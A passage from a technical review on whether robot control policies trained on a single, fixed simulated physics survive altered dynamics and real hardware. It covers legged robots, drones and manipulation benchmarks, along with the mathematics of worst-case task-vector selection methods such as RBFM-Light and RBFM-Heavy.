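Finally, FB-IL copies demonstrated actions that suited the nominal body. A *z* computed from reward labels isn't chosen to match particular actions. The resulting policy could be more or less tolerant of altered dynamics, and the sweep provides no evidence either way.

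### A walking robot with a stuck joint

*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment with a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The researchers first trained four agents, each to walk to a different goal, and then pretrained a single diffusion policy to imitate all four. A diffusion policy gradually refines random noise into a series of actions. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches any of the four goals within 200 steps.

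In normal physics, the pretrained policy succeeded in 41 per cent of episodes. Longhini and colleagues then immobilised the first joint of one leg by setting its command to zero before every simulator step. ANYmal's commands are changes in joint position, so a zero command holds the joint still rather than letting it go limp. The same frozen policy then succeeded in 5 per cent of episodes, a retention of about 12 per cent, although 11 of the 12 joints still responded to commands. With 1,024 test episodes, successes fell from roughly 420 to about 50, a drop far too large to be chance variation between episodes.

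Longhini and colleagues measured how evenly the robot's episodes were divided among the four directions, on a scale where 1 means perfectly evenly. This score fell only from 0.96 to 0.90, which suggests that the robot still headed for different goals as before but could no longer walk to them reliably.

They also tested the policy with small random errors in its observations, which leave the physics unchanged. Its success rate fell to 32 per cent, which is 78 per cent of its normal rate. The stuck joint was clearly more damaging, but the comparison depends on how strong the experimenters made each disturbance.

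We can draw only limited conclusions from the 12 per cent. The policy failed in most episodes even with a healthy body, so it had little margin to begin with. The stuck-joint result has no measure of variation between training runs. A stuck joint also makes walking harder for any policy, so we can't tell how much of the loss was unavoidable.

Choosing four actions at a time could also have contributed, because the policy doesn't react to new observations in between. If a leg fails to move as planned, the policy still sends the next few commands as if it had. Longhini and colleagues did not test shorter action sequences, so this is only a possible explanation.

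When Longhini and colleagues blocked the second joint instead, the robot fell over immediately, and they left that case out of their results. Immobilising one joint can therefore cause anything from a large loss to total failure, depending on the joint.

### Agents that plan with a world model

Mesbah and Wu's maze experiment, which tested the agents Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, shows that a world model can be wrong even when mass and friction stay the same. In every room, the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward one cell, and a step succeeded unless something blocked it.

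Mesbah and Wu trained six copies of each agent in one room for 100,000 steps. They then had the models predict the result of all three actions in every valid position and for every direction the agent could face. They compared the error with the average error in the training room:

G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room)

A value of 0 means no change, and a value of 1 means that the error is ten times larger.

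The clearest test moved the room 26 or 39 cells to the side and kept its layout the same. Errors still grew for models that used global coordinates and stayed much steadier for models that used distances to obstacles, so new layouts can't fully explain the increase. Some of what the models that used coordinates had learned applied only to the coordinates in the training room, and they had not learned a rule such as "forward adds one cell" that worked at every position.

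TD-MPC makes its predictions in an internal code that it learns, but this did not solve the problem. Mesbah and Wu trained simple classifiers to read the agent's direction from that code in the training room. The classifiers sometimes failed in other rooms, so the code for "facing left" could depend on where the agent was.

This matters for altered physics because a heavier robot also reaches new states. A walker with extra mass may sink into deeper crouches than any in its training data. Its world model can then be wrong both because the old physics no longer applies and because the poses are unfamiliar. A larger prediction error on the heavy body doesn't show which is responsible. Experimenters could separate the two causes by also testing the model on the normal body in the same deep crouches.

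Mesbah and Wu measured prediction error rather than return, so we can't tell how much worse the agents would have performed. A tenfold increase in error may be harmless if the original error was tiny. As in the icy fork example, a wrong prediction matters only if it changes which action the agent chooses.

Mesbah and Wu report that Dreamer, the world-model agent that both Prasanna's and Röder's groups extended, also showed weak zero-shot generalisation to new contexts when Prasanna and colleagues used it unmodified.

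### Policies that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. These policies often succeed on standard tests, but there appears to be little direct evidence of how well they perform with a heavier object, an extra payload or a slippery surface.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a large benchmark for robot arms, tests 17 policies, most of them vision-language-action policies, under 42 kinds of change to simulated tabletop tasks, including new camera positions, moved objects and reworded instructions. It deliberately leaves mass, inertia, friction, stiffness and damping unchanged, and its summary of earlier robustness benchmarks doesn't mention tests of these parameters either. Its average scores therefore don't measure how policies handle changed dynamics, such as when a familiar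 cup is full.

The closest it comes to altered dynamics is a permanent change in timing. Depending on the task, this can be a fixed delay or a different control rate, which changes how long each command acts. It can also be a change in how often the policy plans or how many of its planned actions it carries out. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5 per cent of these episodes, and nine of them never succeeded. The benchmark also includes a temporary delay, after which normal timing returns. The results for five policies differ sharply:

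| Policy | Normal timing | Permanent timing change | Temporary delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.0% | 79.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 0.8% | 81.3% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 2.8% | 88.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 4.2% | 87.5% |

The delayed motor in the previous section shows how a permanent delay can do so much more damage than a short one. With the strong policy, the motor's swings grew by about 5 per cent per step. Over 10 steps they would grow by about 60 per cent, which the policy could correct once the delay ended, but over 100 steps they would grow more than a hundredfold. Robot arms are more complicated, so the same mechanism may not be responsible here.

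Two policies did much better under the permanent change. LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7 per cent of episodes and X-VLA in 71.7 per cent, so the altered timing did not make the tasks impossible. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* combines several timing changes in one score, and a different planning schedule isn't a change in physics. The near-zero scores suggest that policies can fail when timing changes, but they don't measure how well policies handle a different mass.

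Even such a test would not isolate the effect of pretraining on one physics, because many of these policies learn from recordings of several different robots. Isolating that effect would require a policy trained on a single robot with fixed loads and surfaces.

The benchmark suggests that sweeps of a single parameter may not predict the loss when several change at once. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9 per cent of episodes when an object's target location moved during the task, and in 65.3 per cent when the robot lost its grip and had to pick the object up again. If the two problems reduced success independently, about 54 per cent of episodes with both would succeed, but only 22.9 per cent did. These are changes in layout, not physics, but two physical changes could combine just as badly.

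## Do policies trained without varied physics work on real robots?

Policies trained without varied physics have worked on some real robots, including a four-legged walker and a small drone, but other robots fell within seconds. The outcome depended on how well the simulator matched the robot, what the policy could sense, and how stiffly the motors followed its commands. Experiments in simulation usually change one physical parameter by a known amount, whereas a real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, by amounts nobody knows exactly.

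### What separates a simulator from a robot

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical robot. The performance gap is the effect of that difference on one policy π:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the policy's expected return. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect for this gap to be small, because a policy can tolerate some errors. But a small gap isn't enough to show success. A policy that falls over immediately in both places has a performance gap of zero, so we also need to know how well the robot performs.

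Some of the reality gap comes from wrong values in the simulator, such as a leg's mass or its resistance to rotation. Other parts come from effects that the simulator leaves out. Simulated motors often deliver the requested torque instantly, but real ones respond late, lose torque to friction and have some play in their gears. Battery voltage also drops under load, which weakens the motors during the fastest movements. Communication and computing delay commands further.

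Contact is even harder to simulate because real feet and floors deform, and friction changes with sliding speed. Simulators typically approximate these effects with a few contact points and simple springs.

A real robot also has to estimate its own state, such as its body's velocity, from noisy sensors, while a simulator can give the policy the exact values. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, adding up its readings for 10 seconds gives a velocity that is wrong by 0.1 m/s. The policy will then respond to movement that isn't happening, even if the simulator's physics is exactly right.

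Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express errors in mass, friction, contact and motors as one missing torque. For a single joint with simulated inertia I, the real motion follows

I × acceleration = τ + τ_gap

where τ is the torque that the policy requested. If the real inertia is 20 per cent higher, τ_gap is −0.2 × I × acceleration. The error is zero at constant speed and largest when the leg changes direction quickly, which helps explain why slow movements often transfer more easily.

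Training can make these errors worse. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that a learning agent can exploit simulator features that don't exist in reality. Pretraining on physics that never varies doesn't penalize a gait for depending on a simulator error, and it favors that gait if it earns more reward.

### The Laikago walked without randomisation

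In 2020, domain randomisation was a common way to prepare walking policies for real robots. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, tested whether the Laikago, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, needed it. They used a simulator with fixed physics to train policies for a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs swing together, and a pace, in which both legs on one side swing together.

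Each policy received the body's height, orientation and velocity, along with the joint angles and speeds. It also received the desired gait, speed and stepping frequency. Its output adjusted the target angles of a rough, hand-designed gait, and a controller in each joint then calculated the torque:

τ = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The gain k_p sets how hard the motor pulls towards its target. Xie and colleagues used a low gain of 40. They trained each policy for six to eight hours on one graphics card, simulating 1,600 robots in parallel.

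They first made the simulated robot's conditions gradually harder until they found the largest change at which it stayed balanced for more than 10 seconds. They tested three separately trained policies per gait in simulation, but only one per gait on the real robot because falls could damage the hardware.

| Limit of what the policy survived | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
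|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 ± 3 kg | 10 kg | 20 ± 3 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest motor gain (normally 40) | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |
| Delay | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11 ± 1° | 4° | 13 ± 1° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6 ± 0° | 6° | 11 ± 0° | 6° |
| Sideways push for 5 seconds | 50 ± 7 N | Not measured | 43 ± 2 N | Not measured |

The policies walked on the real robot without further training. They could also tolerate larger errors than they faced there. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically within 5 per cent of the true value, and the control delay was usually below 4 milliseconds, about a quarter of what the policies could tolerate.

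The simulator predicted some limits well and others badly. Its predictions were accurate for delay in both gaits and for the mass the trotting robot could carry. But the pacing robot carried only 8 kg instead of the predicted 20 kg. Xie and colleagues describe the reality gap as smaller for trotting, which is true overall, although the trotting robot managed a slope of only 4 degrees instead of the predicted 11.

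In the simulated mass test, the researchers made the robot's main body heavier, while on the real robot they put a box of bricks on top. The bricks raised the centre of mass, which may matter more in a pacing gait because the robot's support keeps moving from one side to the other. Some of the 12 kg difference could therefore come from where the load was placed.

Staying up for 10 seconds is also an easy test. As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, a robot can pass while ignoring its commanded speed. A policy that slowed almost to a standstill under 8 kg of bricks would count as a success, and so would one that fell after 11 seconds. The results measure balance under load, but not how well the robot could still walk as commanded.

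The robot ran only one policy per gait, so we also can't tell how much the hardware results would vary between training runs. The choice of policy probably doesn't explain the pacing result, which is far below all the simulated ones. For trotting, the close match between 9 ± 3 and 10 could be partly luck.

The transfer was zero-shot, since the policy's weights stayed frozen, but it took more than copying the network onto the robot. The researchers chose the motor gains by experiment, smoothed the policy's commands, updated those commands every 4 milliseconds instead of every 26, and added offsets to the estimated velocity when the robot drifted.

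### Why the same robot had failed before

The result was surprising because Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, had needed several extra steps to transfer policies to the same robot model. They trained with randomised physics and gave the policy a vector that encoded the current physics. They then ran trial episodes on the real Laikago to search for a vector that worked. Xie and colleagues noted that direct transfer had failed in that earlier work and looked for design choices that could explain the failure.

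One difference was the policy's inputs. Peng and colleagues gave their policy the body's orientation and joint angles from three recent moments and its last three actions, but no direct estimate of body velocity. The other difference was the motor gain. Xie and colleagues report that Peng's was 220, more than five times their own.

They recreated each choice separately. Some pacing policies received no body velocity, and some trotting policies used a motor gain of 160 instead of 220, which could make their robot unstable. They trained both kinds with and without randomisation. The randomised training varied mass by 20 per cent, inertia by 50 per cent, motor gain by 20 in either direction, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

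| Policy | Added mass survived in simulation | Delay survived in simulation | Sideways push survived in simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pace, no body velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pace, no body velocity, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
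| Trot, stiff motors, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

All four altered designs failed on the robot. Randomisation more than doubled the delay they could survive, but delay wasn't the problem on this robot. They tolerated sideways pushes poorly before randomisation and slightly worse after it.

The pacing robots often fell sideways. Without a velocity estimate, a policy can't easily distinguish an upright body that is still from one that is drifting to the left, and the two require different next steps. Xie and colleagues also trained some of these policies with sideways pushes, but those policies failed in a similar way because they still lacked a velocity estimate.

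The stiff motors failed because of contact timing. Suppose a foot lands early and stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target. The controller adds 4 newton-metres of torque with a gain of 40, but 16 with a gain of 160, so the stiff robot forces its leg towards the planned angle even when the ground is in the way. It also sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the policy moved the foot as if it were on the ground when it was still in the air. As in the linear feedback example, a strong reaction that works well in nominal physics can be wrong when the timing changes.

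In this table, added mass is a poor guide to success on the robot. The stiff trotting policies failed on the robot, yet in simulation they survived an average of 18 kg of added mass, twice as much as the version that worked, though this varied widely between training runs. The sideways push is a much better guide, since both designs that transferred survived pushes of at least 43 newtons and none of the others survived more than 22. This pattern was found after the fact in only six designs, but it suggests that the choice of simulated test matters a lot.

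These experiments explain much, but not all, of the disagreement between the two studies. Xie and colleagues never combined both design choices in one policy, and they tested each on only one gait. Peng and colleagues also trained their robot on different movements, imitated from recordings of a real dog, which may have been harder to transfer even with a soft motor gain and a good velocity estimate.

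When Xie and colleagues randomised only delay during training, the longest delay the trotting policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomising all the parameters reduced its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. They recommended finding out which parameter errors matter on a particular robot and randomising only those parameters.

### Measuring the robot instead of varying the simulator

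System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from recordings of the real machine. It makes the nominal physics more accurate, which reduces the dynamics shift between simulation and the real machine. It requires real data before training but none when the policy runs.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, developed a simple version called PACE. They hang the robot in the air, move all its joints back and forth at increasing speed, and record the joint angles for about 20 seconds. They then send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters and look for the lowest

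error = average of (real joint angles − simulated joint angles)²

over the recording. Each joint has four unknowns, namely its inertia, two kinds of friction and an offset in its angle sensor. The whole robot shares one delay, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 unknowns. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

A test of PACE on a real ANYmal, which weighs about 53 kg, compared three policies trained with the same rewards. One used only the manufacturer's description of the robot's body, one used a neural network that predicts the motors' behaviour, and one used PACE. None was trained with randomised motor or body parameters.

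At a commanded forward speed of 1 m/s, the policy without a motor model went out of control within about 3 seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two policies walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s. The failed policy was also unreliable when walking sideways but could still turn on the spot.

So training without randomisation failed with a poor motor model and succeeded with a good one. The values PACE found, a delay of 7.5 milliseconds and friction of around 5 newton-metres for every radian per second of joint speed, help to explain why. At 2 radians per second, that friction uses up about 10 newton-metres, or 11 per cent of a joint's maximum torque. A policy trained without this friction would consistently apply too little torque during fast steps.

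This also fits the Laikago results. Xie and colleagues had warned that ANYmal's different motors might need extra modelling. The Laikago simulator was already accurate enough for a policy with soft motor gains, but the ANYmal simulator wasn't.

Bjelonic and colleagues used PACE on two other four-legged robots, which they studied in detail, and on more than ten further systems. This is much broader evidence than results from one Laikago. But the training physics was not completely fixed. Ground friction, pushes and terrain still varied, and the policy's sensor readings contained noise. The study shows that measured motor parameters can replace randomised ones, but not whether the policies would have walked without the other variation.

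Fitted parameters can also be physically wrong even when the fit is good. On another of their robots, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times the value expected from its motor. Bjelonic and colleagues think the figure also reflects errors in the leg's mass and an effect of the motor's software. That is fine as long as those errors stay the same. They warn that temperature and ageing change the parameters, so the simulator may gradually become less accurate for that robot.

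The method can also miss limits that never appear in the recording. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation, but the real robot reached only about 3 m/s because its battery couldn't supply more current. That limit would never have appeared in a recording of the legs swinging gently in the air.

### A drone trained with the wrong mass

In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran what is probably the clearest hardware test of a policy trained on a single, inaccurate physics model. They measured the mass, inertia, motor response time and thrust of the Crazyflie, a very small drone with four propellers. A policy trained with these values and no randomisation flew a figure of eight with an average error of 2.8 cm.

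The researchers then raised one simulator value at a time to 30 per cent above its correct level, trained a new policy each time and flew it on the unchanged drone. This reverses the usual experiment by changing the training physics instead of the robot. They also trained policies with randomisation around both the wrong and the correct values.

| Parameter | 30% too high, fixed | 30% too high, randomised by ±30% | Correct, randomised by ±10% | Correct, randomised by ±30% |
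|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 4.1 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Inertia | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm | 3.6 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Motor response time | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm | 4.0 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Thrust | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.4 cm | 5.0 cm |

The effect of the same 30 per cent error depended on which physical parameter was wrong. A wrong motor response time added less than a centimetre to the flight error, while wrong thrust almost quadrupled it. The policy trained with the wrong mass couldn't complete the task.

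Randomisation fixed the policy trained with the wrong thrust but not the one trained with the wrong mass, even though the training range included the true mass. The simulated mass was centred on 1.3 times the true value and varied by 30 per cent, which gives a range from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass. The real drone was close to the lower edge of that range, and most of the simulated drones were much heavier.

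When the measured values were correct, every form of randomisation in the table made this drone's tracking worse on this task. All the flights used the same unmodified aircraft, so they didn't test what would happen if the drone later picked up a load.

For each setting, Chen and colleagues flew one policy chosen at random from three training runs, so the variation they report comes from repeated flights, not repeated training. They also measured error only in the horizontal plane. Wrong values for mass and thrust directly affect lift, so a policy could lose height without its score getting worse.

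As in the Laikago study, design choices mattered as much as the physics. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of discouraging jerky commands. Penalising the change from one command to the next gave the 2.8 cm error. The same flight failed when they instead penalised a measure of jerkiness in the drone's path, or when they smoothed the commands with a filter. Halving the policy's command rate from 100 to 50 per second doubled the error to 5.6 cm.

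### Robots that can't stand still safely

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two wheels and a moving upper body. It falls over if it stops balancing, so it tolerates much less error than a four-legged robot, which can recover from many small errors because it has a wide base. With the full method, the robot rode all the sections of a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail at an average of 3.26 m/s.

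A policy trained without randomisation or noise survived about as well in simulation as the version trained with both, but it fell instantly on the real robot.

This is the most direct recent evidence against relying on nominal training alone, but Jenelten and colleagues removed randomisation and noise together, so we can't tell which one the robot needed. Noisy sensor readings alone could destabilise a robot that must constantly correct its balance, even if the simulator modelled its mass and motors exactly.

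The result also shows that a good simulator score is weak evidence that a policy will work on the robot. Two policies with similar simulated scores behaved completely differently on the hardware, so survival under nominal physics couldn't have identified the safe one. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking the correlation between simulated and real scores over several policies. A correlation near 1 means improvements in simulation usually carry over to the robot.

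Humanoids have a similar balance problem, but the evidence about them is weaker. Recent projects nearly always use some randomisation:

| Study | What varied in training | What the study reports about transfer |
|---|---|---|
| *HiLo* | A light form of randomisation | Enough for the real robot; stronger randomisation would make movements less smooth |
| *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* | Pushes, delay, motor gains, mass and friction | Used to make transfer to two humanoids more robust |
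| *HumanX* | Object properties, friction, centre of mass, sensor noise and outside forces | "Particularly important" for robust deployment |

*HiLo* (2025) comes closest to a useful comparison because it includes a policy trained without randomisation. It measures how often the humanoid follows a recorded movement under each policy without breaking the rules that end a training episode early. Its real-robot result supports using light randomisation, but doesn't show that randomisation is unnecessary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) and *HumanX* (2026) describe what their developers relied on, but don't show what would have happened without it. BFM-Zero, a behaviour foundation model for a real humanoid, was also trained with varied physics.

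Xie and colleagues list earlier work on Cassie, a two-legged robot with no arms, among the successes without dynamics randomisation. Peng and colleagues credit careful system identification for that result. However, Bjelonic and colleagues describe the same work as combining system identification with randomisation, so it isn't a very secure example.

Cha and colleagues show that humanoids can fail even after training with randomised physics. They trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg, with varied mass, friction, motor properties and delay. The robot walked on a slippery, uneven laboratory floor, but on a gym mat 6 cm thick it fell with the policies from every training run.

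The training had varied the ground's friction but not its softness. A policy can therefore be trained on many variations in physics without being trained on the one that makes it fail. Cha and colleagues avoided the falls by adding changing torques to the simulated joints, which could imitate effects that the simulator's settings couldn't produce. They didn't test a policy trained without variation, so their results don't show whether nominal training would have been enough on the hard floor.

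### Robot arms and contact

For manipulation, where robots grasp or move objects, the literature from 2025 and 2026 seems to include many successful arms but no clear, direct test of how training without varied physics affects performance. A useful test would train two otherwise identical policies, one with varied physics and one without, and compare them on the same real arm.

Xie and colleagues cite an older system that learned to cut surgical gauze among those that transferred without dynamics randomisation. Aljalbout and colleagues report that engineers have used system identification successfully for manipulation, and that slow movements transfer more reliably because forces from acceleration matter less. But these successes don't show which parts of each system were necessary.

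Results from walking robots may not carry over to manipulation, for which Muratore and colleagues single out friction and contact models as decisive. PACE avoids all contact while collecting data, which was enough for walking once training also varied ground friction. Recording an arm moving through empty air in the same way could give an excellent model of its motors, but the data would contain no information about how a wet cup slips between its fingers.

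A simulator's definition of success can also differ from what the real task requires. *Physical AI* (2026) separates errors in dynamics from errors in sensor readings, in the situations training covers and in how the simulator judges success. For example, a simulator might count a grasp as successful as soon as the fingers close around a cup, even if the real cup would slip out when the arm lifted it. The developers would have to change the success rule to require the arm to lift the cup and keep hold of it, because more accurate motor parameters wouldn't fix the problem.

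## Can a nominal-only agent be made robust without varied training physics?

Developers can make a nominal-only agent more robust without any data from altered physics, but current methods have much weaker theoretical guarantees than their simulation results suggest. The most recent method keeps the pretrained networks unchanged and chooses a more cautious task vector. An older one learns a model of the nominal physics and distorts its predictions while the policy trains. Researchers have also trained several different solutions to one task, in the hope that at least one still works when the physics changes.

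### RBFM-Light: a task vector for the worst case

RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy differ from FB-IL only in how they compute the task vector *z*, and they usually kept more return than FB-IL in simulated tests by Agrawal and colleagues.

FB-IL looks for the *z* whose policy copies the demonstrator best on average. It minimises

E[ℓ_z(s)], with ℓ_z(s) = ‖π_z(s) − π_D(s)‖²

where π_D is the demonstrator's policy and the average runs over the demonstrated states. If the body were heavier, the same demonstrator would pass through different states, or through the same states in different proportions. The robust variants therefore minimise the average copying error under the worst dynamics T in an uncertainty set:

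max over T of E_T[ℓ_z(s)]

The set contains all dynamics that move at most a share ε′ of the next-state probability for every state and action. This share is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is half the L1 distance in the simulation lemma.

The demonstrations come only from nominal physics, so the agent can't sample from T. Agrawal and colleagues get around this by working with the demonstrator's occupancy, the share of discounted time it spends in each state:

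ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

Altered dynamics can move at most ε′ of the probability in one step, and so at most tε′ in t steps. Adding this up with the discount weights gives

change in occupancy ≤ (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ tε′ = γε′/(1 − γ)

If ε denotes the right-hand side, every T in the uncertainty set produces an occupancy within ε of the nominal one. RBFM-Light guards against the set of all distributions within that distance, called a total-variation ball, which includes some that no T could produce. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst case over the uncertainty set.

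An imaginary adversary who wants to raise the average error as much as possible would take a share ε of the probability from the states with the smallest errors and give it to the state with the largest. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the result with a dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, λ:

worst case = min over λ of { E[(ℓ − λ)₊] + ε(ℓ_max − λ)₊ + λ }

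Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the nominal demonstrations. To see where the formula comes from, take any λ and any distribution in the ball:

E_new[ℓ] ≤ λ + E_new[(ℓ − λ)₊] ≤ λ + E[(ℓ − λ)₊] + ε(ℓ_max − λ)₊

The first step replaces negative differences with zero. The second holds because moving a share ε of the probability raises the average of a non-negative quantity by at most ε times its maximum. Every λ therefore gives an upper limit on the worst case, and the best λ gives the worst case exactly.

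Suppose four demonstrated states are equally likely, with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and ε is 0.25. The mean error is 2. The adversary moves 0.25 of the probability from a state with error 1 to the state with error 5, which then has probability 0.5, so the worst-case mean error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. In the dual formula, λ = 1 gives 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 3. Other values of λ give more, such as 3.25 for λ = 0 and 3.5 for λ = 2.

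Suppose another task vector had an error of 2.2 in all four states. FB-IL would still choose the first vector because its mean error is lower, while RBFM-Light would choose the second because its worst-case error is 2.2 instead of 3.

The optimisation starts from FB-IL's value of *z*. Each of 5,000 steps draws 512 demonstrated states, finds the best λ and then adjusts *z* to lower the worst case. Agrawal and colleagues set ε to 0.8, so the adversary puts 80 per cent of the weight on the worst-copied state in each batch and spreads the other 20 per cent over the worst-copied fifth. RBFM-Light therefore comes close to minimising the largest copying error.

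### RBFM-Heavy: only weights that some physics could produce

RBFM-Light can be too pessimistic. In another invented example, every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C, where the agent stays. With γ = 0.9, A accounts for 10 per cent of discounted time. If the copying error is 5 in A and 1 elsewhere, the average is 1.4. With ε = 0.2, RBFM-Light's adversary raises A's share to 30 per cent and the average to 2.2. But A's actual share stays at 10 per cent, because the agent visits A only once per episode whether the physics moves it to B or C.

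RBFM-Heavy rules this out with a flow constraint, which requires the time spent in each state to match the ways of getting there. The constraint comes from the earlier single-task method BE-DROIL, which Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*. It reads

Σ ρ(s, a, s′) = π_D(a | s) × [(1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s̃, ã, s)]

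The left side adds up the steps that leave s by action a. On the right, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the second sum covers the steps that arrive in s from any earlier state s̃ and action ã. In the example, the constraint fixes A's share at 10 per cent, so the worst case stays at 1.4.

The occupancy now covers triplets of state, action and next state. If it covered only states and actions, arrivals in s would depend on the unknown T. With triplets, the adversary chooses T implicitly, because T(s′ | s, a) is the triplet's share of the occupancy divided by the total share of s and a. The extra next state adds ε′ to the occupancy bound, which becomes ε′/(1 − γ).

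To solve this problem, Agrawal and colleagues turn the constraints into prices, known as Lagrange multipliers. Q(s, a) is the price of breaking the flow constraint, and τ is the price of moving away from the nominal occupancy. Let *w* be a triplet's altered share divided by its nominal share. After rearrangement, the adversary's gain per unit of weight on a triplet is

c = ℓ_z(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

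where a′ is the demonstrator's action in s′. Q behaves like a value function for copying errors, so *c* is positive when a step leads to more error than Q predicted. The adversary maximises wc − τf(w) separately for each triplet, where f is the cost of moving the weight away from 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(c/τ))

For total variation, f(w) is ½|w − 1|, which has a corner at 1 and no usable inverse derivative. Agrawal and colleagues use the smooth approximation f(w) = ½ log cosh(w − 1), which gives

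w = max(0, 1 + artanh(2c/τ))

A triplet with c = 0 keeps its nominal weight of 1. The weight rises to 1.69 when c/τ is 0.3 and falls to 0.31 when c/τ is −0.3.

The algorithm alternates between the two sides. It calculates *w* for 512 recorded triplets, adjusts Q and τ, and then adjusts *z* to lower the copying error weighted by *w*. It repeats this 5,000 times. Q is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its input is the output of the frozen network F instead of the raw state, which keeps the search fast.

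### What the derivation secures

The occupancy bound is nearly uninformative at a high discount factor. RBFM-Heavy uses γ = 0.99, so dynamics that move 1 per cent of the probability per step give a bound of 1, the largest value total variation can take. A radius of 0.8 is therefore guaranteed to cover only dynamics that move at most 0.8 per cent of the probability per step. The overlap argument that Lobel and Parr used for the simulation lemma would raise this limit to about 4 per cent.

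Neither figure helps much in deterministic physics, where even an extra gram makes ε′ equal to 1 and no radius below 1 is guaranteed to cover the change. The theory therefore doesn't apply to the heavier walker or the stronger gravity in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments.

The adversary can also only reweight recorded steps. If a heavy walker sinks into a crouch that isn't in any of the four demonstrations, that crouch gets no weight in either variant, no matter how large the radius is.

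RBFM-Heavy has a further problem when the demonstrator and the physics are both deterministic. Each recorded state then normally has only one recorded successor, so exact flow constraints fix every weight at its nominal value. This leaves the adversary with nothing to vary, and RBFM-Heavy would reduce to ordinary imitation.

The practical algorithm enforces the constraints only approximately. The small network Q can't represent a separate multiplier for every state, and the algorithm treats every demonstrated state as a possible starting state because four real starting states are too few. Any advantage over FB-IL in these simulators must then come from these approximations or other differences in the search, such as its 5,000 steps instead of 3,000. Varying the size of Q would help determine which.

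Even an exact guarantee would limit only the copying error, not the loss of return, because the target actions are still those of the nominal demonstrator. At the icy fork, a demonstrator who knows only good ice takes the short route, and an agent that copies it perfectly has zero error under all dynamics. The robust variants would have no error left to reduce, and the agent would keep landing in the ditch. The networks contain the safe route, which z = (1, −5) selects, but these objectives give no reason to choose that vector.

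Choosing *z* also can't create a new behaviour. If none of the policies the agent learned in nominal physics can move a heavy leg properly, a more careful search over *z* won't help.

The robust variants may simply be better than FB-IL at copying recoveries from slightly bad poses. Demonstrations contain few of these recoveries, so FB-IL can copy them badly without raising its average error much. The robust variants give badly copied states more weight. A heavier body probably needs the recoveries more often. This explanation fits the results, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test it.

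The single-task experiments with BE-DROIL show that the same objective can help without a pretrained BFM. Agrawal and colleagues trained policies from demonstrations of four simulated bodies, then changed properties such as gravity, damping and joint stiffness. The performance of ordinary imitation policies deteriorated quickly. BE-DROIL performed best under these changes on the one-legged hopper, the walker and the four-legged ant. On the cheetah, it declined more steeply than the older robust method DRBC when damping or friction increased. The team tuned BE-DROIL once, on the ant, while DRBC had separate settings for each body, so the cheetah result partly reflects tuning.

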